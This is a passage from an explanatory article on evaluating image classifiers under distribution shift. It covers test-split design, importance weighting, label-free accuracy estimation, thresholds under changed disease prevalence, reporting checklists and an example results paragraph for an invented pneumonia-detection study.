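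ImageNet accuracy predicts the order of models on another test set better when the new images are more like ImageNet's. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found that, for models pretrained without labels, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and adversarially filtered photographs.

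Training on new images doesn't necessarily change how models rank. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes work by Salaudeen and Hardt, who trained six well-known network designs from ImageNet's history on ImageNot, a collection built to differ from ImageNet. The designs brought gains similar to those on ImageNet.

ImageNet accuracy is less reliable for predicting how models rank on scientific images. *BioBench* (2025) compared 46 pretrained models on nine scientific tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.55 between ImageNet accuracy and performance on those tasks. In about 22% of pairs, the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy did worse on the scientific tasks. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the correlation fell to 0.42 and the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose to 30%. Some of that drop is expected, because strong models have similar ImageNet scores and small differences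 are more easily reversed. The drop still matters because developers usually choose between strong models.

### When an IID ranking is good enough

The ranking on a random split is a reasonable substitute for the ranking on a shifted split when the new images show the same classes and come from a similar source, the models were trained on similar data, and one model has a clear lead. A developer choosing a network for new photographs of everyday objects can usually meet these conditions. The ranking may also hold across larger changes, as it did on FMoW, but only a test on shifted images can confirm that.

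The order of models on the original test split is a poor guide for choosing between versions of one network that will go to a new hospital, or between models with very different pretraining. It can also fail when the images change in kind, from photographs to sketches or microscope slides, or when a cue such as a chest tube in an X-ray may stop predicting the label. A separate benchmark for spurious cues may not show which model to choose either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one such benchmark often did poorly on another. They advise using the benchmark most similar to the intended use.

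A few hundred labelled target images are usually enough to reveal a large reversal between two models, just as they are usually enough for choosing settings. If a model may be relying on a cue, the developer should choose images on which the cue misleads, such as X-rays that show a collapsed lung but no chest tube, and report accuracy on them separately.

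## How should a result be reported so that it describes real use?

A hospital needs to know how many mistakes to expect from a model, as well as which model is best. To estimate this, developers need to test the model on images like the ones it will process, so they should describe those images before dividing the collection. One sentence is enough, such as "chest X-rays of adults at hospitals that supplied no training images, from next year on". Because both the hospital and the year will be new in this example, the test images should come from a hospital left out of training and be more recent than the training images.

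Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluating language systems. They concluded that the choice between random and adversarial tests depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The same applies to tests of image models.

| What will be new in use | Split that imitates it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Further images of the same patients, forms or street corners | Random, with related images about as common as in use | Readers apply the score to new patients or places |
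| New patients at the same hospitals | By patient | Few patients, however many images |
| New hospitals | Whole hospitals held out, each in turn if possible | A few hospitals give a very rough average |
| Later years | Earlier images for training, later ones for testing | The score goes out of date |
| Places between labelled ones on a map | Blocks with the same distances to labelled images as in use | Blocks that are too large make the score too low |
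| New kinds within a class, such as other breeds | Whole subclasses held out | The score depends on how different the held-out kinds are |
| A change that nobody can name yet | Random, plus one or more adversarial splits | Readers take a stress test for an estimate of accuracy in use |

More images from the same hospitals barely improve an estimate of accuracy at new hospitals, as with repeated pictures of the same patients. Baygin and colleagues warn that estimates for new medical centres are very uncertain when there are few centres. Suppose a model scores 91%, 88%, 84% and 73% at four held-out hospitals. The average is 84%, but a standard 95% interval for the average over all such hospitals is about 71% to 97%, even if each hospital supplied 10,000 images.

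### Adjusting a score to the mix in use

Sometimes the test set contains every kind of image the model will be used on, but in different proportions from real use. If the developers know the real proportions, they can use them in the weighted average from the first section. Suppose a skin cancer classifier is tested on 1,000 photographs, mostly taken with a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin camera), but its users will mostly take photographs with phones.

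| Device | Test images | Accuracy | Share in test | Share in use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatoscope | 800 | 92% | 80% | 30% | 0.375 |
| New phone | 150 | 84% | 15% | 40% | 2.67 |
| Old phone | 50 | 70% | 5% | 30% | 6 |

Accuracy is 89.7% on the test set but 82.2% for the mix of photographs found in real use. The last column gives each photograph's importance weight, w(x) = q(x) / p(x), as in the section on validation sets.

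The adjusted score is less precise, because the 50 old-phone photographs now determine 30% of it. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 2,979, or about 336, so the 1,000 weighted photographs estimate accuracy about as precisely as 336 unweighted ones would. The standard error rises from 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points. A report that gives a weighted score should also give the effective sample size.

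Developers can limit the loss of effective sample size by capping the largest weights, one of the remedies listed in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), but the cap also biases the estimate. Capping the old-phone weight at 3 raises the effective sample size to 443 and the score to 84.4%, which is 2.2 points too high.

If nobody recorded the devices, developers have to estimate the weights from the images, usually from their embeddings. Estimating p and q directly works badly when each embedding has hundreds of numbers. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) reports that such estimates failed for sound recordings, so the researchers first reduced each embedding to eight numbers. Such a reduction can discard the difference that affects accuracy. The classifier method from the section on validation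 sets avoids estimating p and q separately, but it can produce a few enormous weights.

No weighting can account for a kind of image that the test set lacks. Suppose 10% of the photographs in use will be stills from video calls, but the 1,000 test photographs include none. The weight for stills would be 0.1 divided by zero. If the other 90% have the mix in the table, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 74% (every still wrong) to 84% (every still right). A program that estimates weights from embeddings may still return 82.2% without warning. The developers should report the range or collect some stills for the test set.

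A small labelled sample from the target can reveal whether the change is a covariate shift, as weighting requires. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use one to divide the rise in error between source and target into three parts. They first define a shared distribution, which favours images that are common in both places:

s(x) proportional to p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

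They then move from source to target in three steps and measure the change in average error at each:

1. From all source images to the shared ones, with source labels. A rise means the target has more of the familiar images that the model already found hard.
2. From source labels to target labels, on the shared images. A rise means that similar images now have different correct answers, or less predictable ones.
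3. From the shared images to all target images, with target labels. A rise means the model does badly on images that were rare or absent in the source.

The three changes add up to the whole rise in error. If most of the rise comes from the second change, reweighting old test images will give a wrong estimate of the error, and the developers will need labels for images from the target.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

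Several methods estimate accuracy on unlabelled target images from the model's confidence, usually the probability it gives to its chosen class. The simplest uses the average confidence as the estimate, which is usually too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its labelled validation images. ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed, say 0.7. If 78% of the images from a new hospital exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 78%. In the paper's experiments, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

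The same paper proves that no such method can work for every shift. An invented example shows why. At a clinic, 20% of chest X-rays show a shadow. Half of the patients with a shadow have pneumonia, and nobody without one does. A model that answers "pneumonia" whenever it detects a shadow is right on 90% of the X-rays. At a second clinic, 40% of the X-rays show a shadow, and the clinic has no labels.

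- Under covariate shift, a shadow still means pneumonia half the time. The model is wrong on half of the shadows, so its accuracy falls to 80%.
- Under label shift, pneumonia has become more common, but shadows are as rare among healthy people as before (one in nine). Then 32.5% of patients must have pneumonia to produce so many shadows, and accuracy rises to 92.5%.

The unlabelled X-rays are identical in both cases, so someone has to know from another source why there are more shadows.

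The methods have since improved. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, MOVAL, that corrects the confidence separately for each predicted class and averages several kinds of confidence score. It was tested on three classification tasks with 197 shifts: 190 artificial corruptions of small pictures and seven skin lesion collections from other institutions. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true values on average, in percentage points.

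| Measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Sensitivity (share of each class found) | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| F1 score | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Precision (share of each answer that is right) | 27.3 | 24.1 |

An average error of three points is small enough for an estimate of overall accuracy to be useful, but an error of 16 points in sensitivity is far too large for a hospital that needs to know how many cancers a model misses. The three-point figure may also be optimistic for a new user, because the team combined different methods for different tasks and measures. Li and colleagues recommend checking against a small labelled sample when the shift is severe.

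A few hundred target images are again enough to estimate accuracy. For a model with 80% accuracy, a score on about 110 randomly chosen target images also differs from the true accuracy by three points on average. With 300 images, the average difference is under two points. Unlike MOVAL's estimate, this score requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

Estimates without labels are also used to rank models, and their reliability varies even more for this purpose. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures. ATC's ranking had a correlation of 0.994 with the true ranking on ImageNet-V2 but only 0.111 on the Camelyon17 tumour slides, where it was close to useless. A measure that rewards predictions for being both confident and spread over many classes was more consistent, with correlations of 0.939 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.772 on Camelyon17. It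 becomes less reliable when some classes are much rarer than others, as diseases usually are.

### When somebody decides which images get a label

Whether an image has a label can depend on the patient. If a hospital confirms pneumonia only in patients whom a doctor sends for a further scan, its labelled X-rays will mostly show people who looked ill. A test set drawn from those X-rays does not represent the hospital's other patients or those of a new hospital.

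Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, treat both problems together. Let π(x) be the chance that a source patient with characteristics x gets a label. Then

error in the target = average over the source of [q(x) / p(x)] × [1 / π(x)] × error(x)

where unlabelled patients count as zero. If a kind of patient is twice as common in the target and only one in four gets a label, each labelled patient of that kind has a weight of 2 × 4 = 8.

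The formula depends on four assumptions:

1. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, getting a label has nothing to do with the true diagnosis.
2. The same characteristics imply the same risk of disease in both places.
3. Every kind of patient has some chance of getting a label.
4. No kind of patient is enormously more common in the target than in the source.

Weights this large make the estimate noisy, so Ulichney and Coston train a second model to predict the first model's error from a patient's characteristics. They average its predictions over the target patients and use the weights only to correct the second model's mistakes.

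They tested this on intensive-care records from US hospitals, not on images. They kept the real patient characteristics, simulated the outcomes, and made older patients less likely to have a label. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the source hospital. Estimators that corrected only for the shift, or only for the missing labels, were often far from the true value. With real laboratory results, the estimators sometimes disagreed, and nobody could tell which was right because the untested patients' results are unknown.

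The first assumption is the most doubtful for medical images. A doctor may order a scan because the patient looks grey and breathless, a sign of disease that no record mentions. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor of this kind, every estimator became biased. Who gets a label can also depend on access to care. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people in high-income areas, who may find it easier to attend appointments. A hospital that can afford it should confirm the diagnosis for a random sample of all its patients, including those the doctors would not have sent for a scan.

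### Thresholds and probabilities

A change in how common a disease is affects which threshold to choose and how likely an alarm is to be correct. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers detection of early cancer in the gullet, cites work that identifies a need for care in recalibrating the model, setting the threshold and measuring performance after such a change.

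Suppose a model finds 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In a test set where half the patients are sick, 90% of the patients it flags are sick. In a clinic where 5% are sick, it flags 14% of patients, and only 32% of those are sick. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are 90% in both places, so neither shows this difference.

The clinic also can't read the disease rate off the share of alarms, which is 14% when the true rate is 5%. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that this kind of counting is biased under some shifts. If the model's two rates are the same as in the test, simple algebra recovers the true one:

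disease rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%

Vangala and colleagues measured how much the choice of threshold affects a score in their pneumonia study, where the official test set differed from the training pool. They replaced the default threshold of 0.5 with the one that gave the best balanced accuracy on the validation set, which changed balanced accuracy on the test set by 0.090 on average. Choosing thresholds on the test labels would have added another 0.083, so the validation thresholds transferred only partly to the test set. Setting the threshold so that the share of X-rays flagged matched an assumed pneumonia rate closed 92% of that gap. This method requires a trustworthy figure for the disease rate but no target labels.

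Vangala and colleagues report that eight pretrained architectures differ by only 0.026 in AUROC, and conclude that several evaluation choices matter more than architecture. But their results table lists EfficientNet-B0 at 0.893 and ViT-B/16 at 0.974, a difference of 0.081. Training the whole network instead of only its last layer changed AUROC by 0.044 on average, which is more than the reported difference but less than the one in the table. The finding about thresholds is better supported. The best and worst of the eight architectures differ by 0.060 in balanced accuracy, less than the average effect of the threshold.

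The training method also changed how the eight networks ranked. DenseNet-121 had the highest balanced accuracy when only the last layer was trained, and the second lowest when the whole network was trained.

Calibration also carried over poorly from the validation set to the test set. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the images where its confidence is 90%. The team tried to correct the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number chosen on the validation set. On the test set, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it grew in 9 of 26 training runs. Developers who describe their model as calibrated should therefore report which images they used to fit the correction and which they used to check it.

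### What should accompany the score?

Vangala and colleagues recommend reporting seven things with any headline score:

1. the split
2. whether the pretrained layers were frozen or trained further
3. the decision threshold and how the developers chose it
4. a measure that reveals the effect of unequal class sizes
5. how and where the developers fitted the calibration
6. the uncertainty, or a proper paired comparison between models
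7. a basic check for a shift between training and test images, where practical

Published guidelines already cover most of what a report should include. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for clinical prediction models, covers the evaluation data, thresholds, calibration and uncertainty. It also requires authors to explain how they divided their data and how the development and evaluation data differ in setting, eligibility and outcome. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging first published in 2020, requires the size of each part of the data, the method of assigning images, and the level at which the parts are separate (image, study, patient or institution), which would be enough to reveal a split by slice. REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for research that uses machine learning in any field, adds duplicates and other dependencies between training and test data, and requires authors to name the population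 to which their claims apply.

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should keep training and test sets independent, and consider whether shared patients, sites or methods of acquiring data could make them dependent. The test data should also represent the patients the device is intended for.

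Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical and practical setting of use, as far as that purpose requires. The instructions for users must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. A high score on a random split of one hospital's data would be weak evidence that a system intended for use across Europe meets these requirements.

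None of these documents prescribes one kind of split for every use. A paper can complete every item on a checklist and still report a random split for a model meant for new hospitals. The checklist helps because readers can then notice that the split doesn't match the intended use.

### Choosing a split after seeing the scores

Larson and Shah warn that with the 31 splitting methods in their library, a developer can easily find a split that makes a model look better or worse. Suppose a developer compares two equally good models on 31 splits, using a test that gives a false "significant" difference 5% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%. The true figure is lower because splits of the same collection share images, but varying each method's settings and random seeds gives the developer more chances to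 find a false difference.

Developers can also inflate reported accuracy by trying several random splits and reporting the best score. The highest score from 20 independent test sets is on average about 1.9 standard errors too high. For a model with 90% accuracy and 1,000 test images, that is 1.8 points, enough to make an ordinary result look like an advance. The developer may not mean to deceive anyone, since it is natural to look for a fault in the split only when the score is disappointing.

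Developers should fix the split before training any model and publish a dated list of the images in each part. They then can't choose the split by its result, and readers can check whether the developers reported every split they planned. Larson and Shah also recommend giving the random-split score alongside the score from any other split.

A developer can commit in advance to a split that is too easy, though the published intended use makes this easier for others to spot. A single random split can also give an unusually high or low accuracy by chance, so it is better to fix several seeds in advance and report the average and the range. If the developers already know from earlier work which hospital is hardest, a date on the list proves little. Drawing the held-out hospital by lot prevents them from choosing an easier one.

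### A model results paragraph

The following paragraph describes an invented study. It gives the number of groups compared because the lowest of several scores is low partly by chance.

> The model detects pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults and is meant for hospitals that supplied no training images. The collection has one X-ray from each of 13,000 patients at six hospitals. Before training, the developers chose one hospital at random (seed 7) and set aside all 3,000 of its patients. They randomly divided the other 10,000 patients into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same proportion of pneumonia cases in each part (seed 20). They found no duplicate images across the parts, and published the lists on 2 March 2026. They then trained all layers of a pretrained ResNet-50 five times (seeds 1 to 5) and chose each network's threshold on the validation patients.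 Average balanced accuracy was 91.0% on the random test set (95% interval 89.4% to 92.6%) and 83.0% at the held-out hospital (80.6% to 85.4%). At that hospital, 10% of patients had pneumonia. The networks found 78% of these cases, and 42% of the patients they flagged had the disease. Of eight groups chosen in advance, patients X-rayed in bed had the lowest balanced accuracy, 74.0% (69.1% to 78.9%, 600 patients). A classifier could easily distinguish the held-out hospital's X-rays from the training images (AUROC 0.93). The networks were overconfident there even after calibration on the validation patients, so users should not read their outputs as probabilities. The intervals cover only chance differences between patients, so accuracy at another new hospital could fall outside them. The developers tested no other splits.
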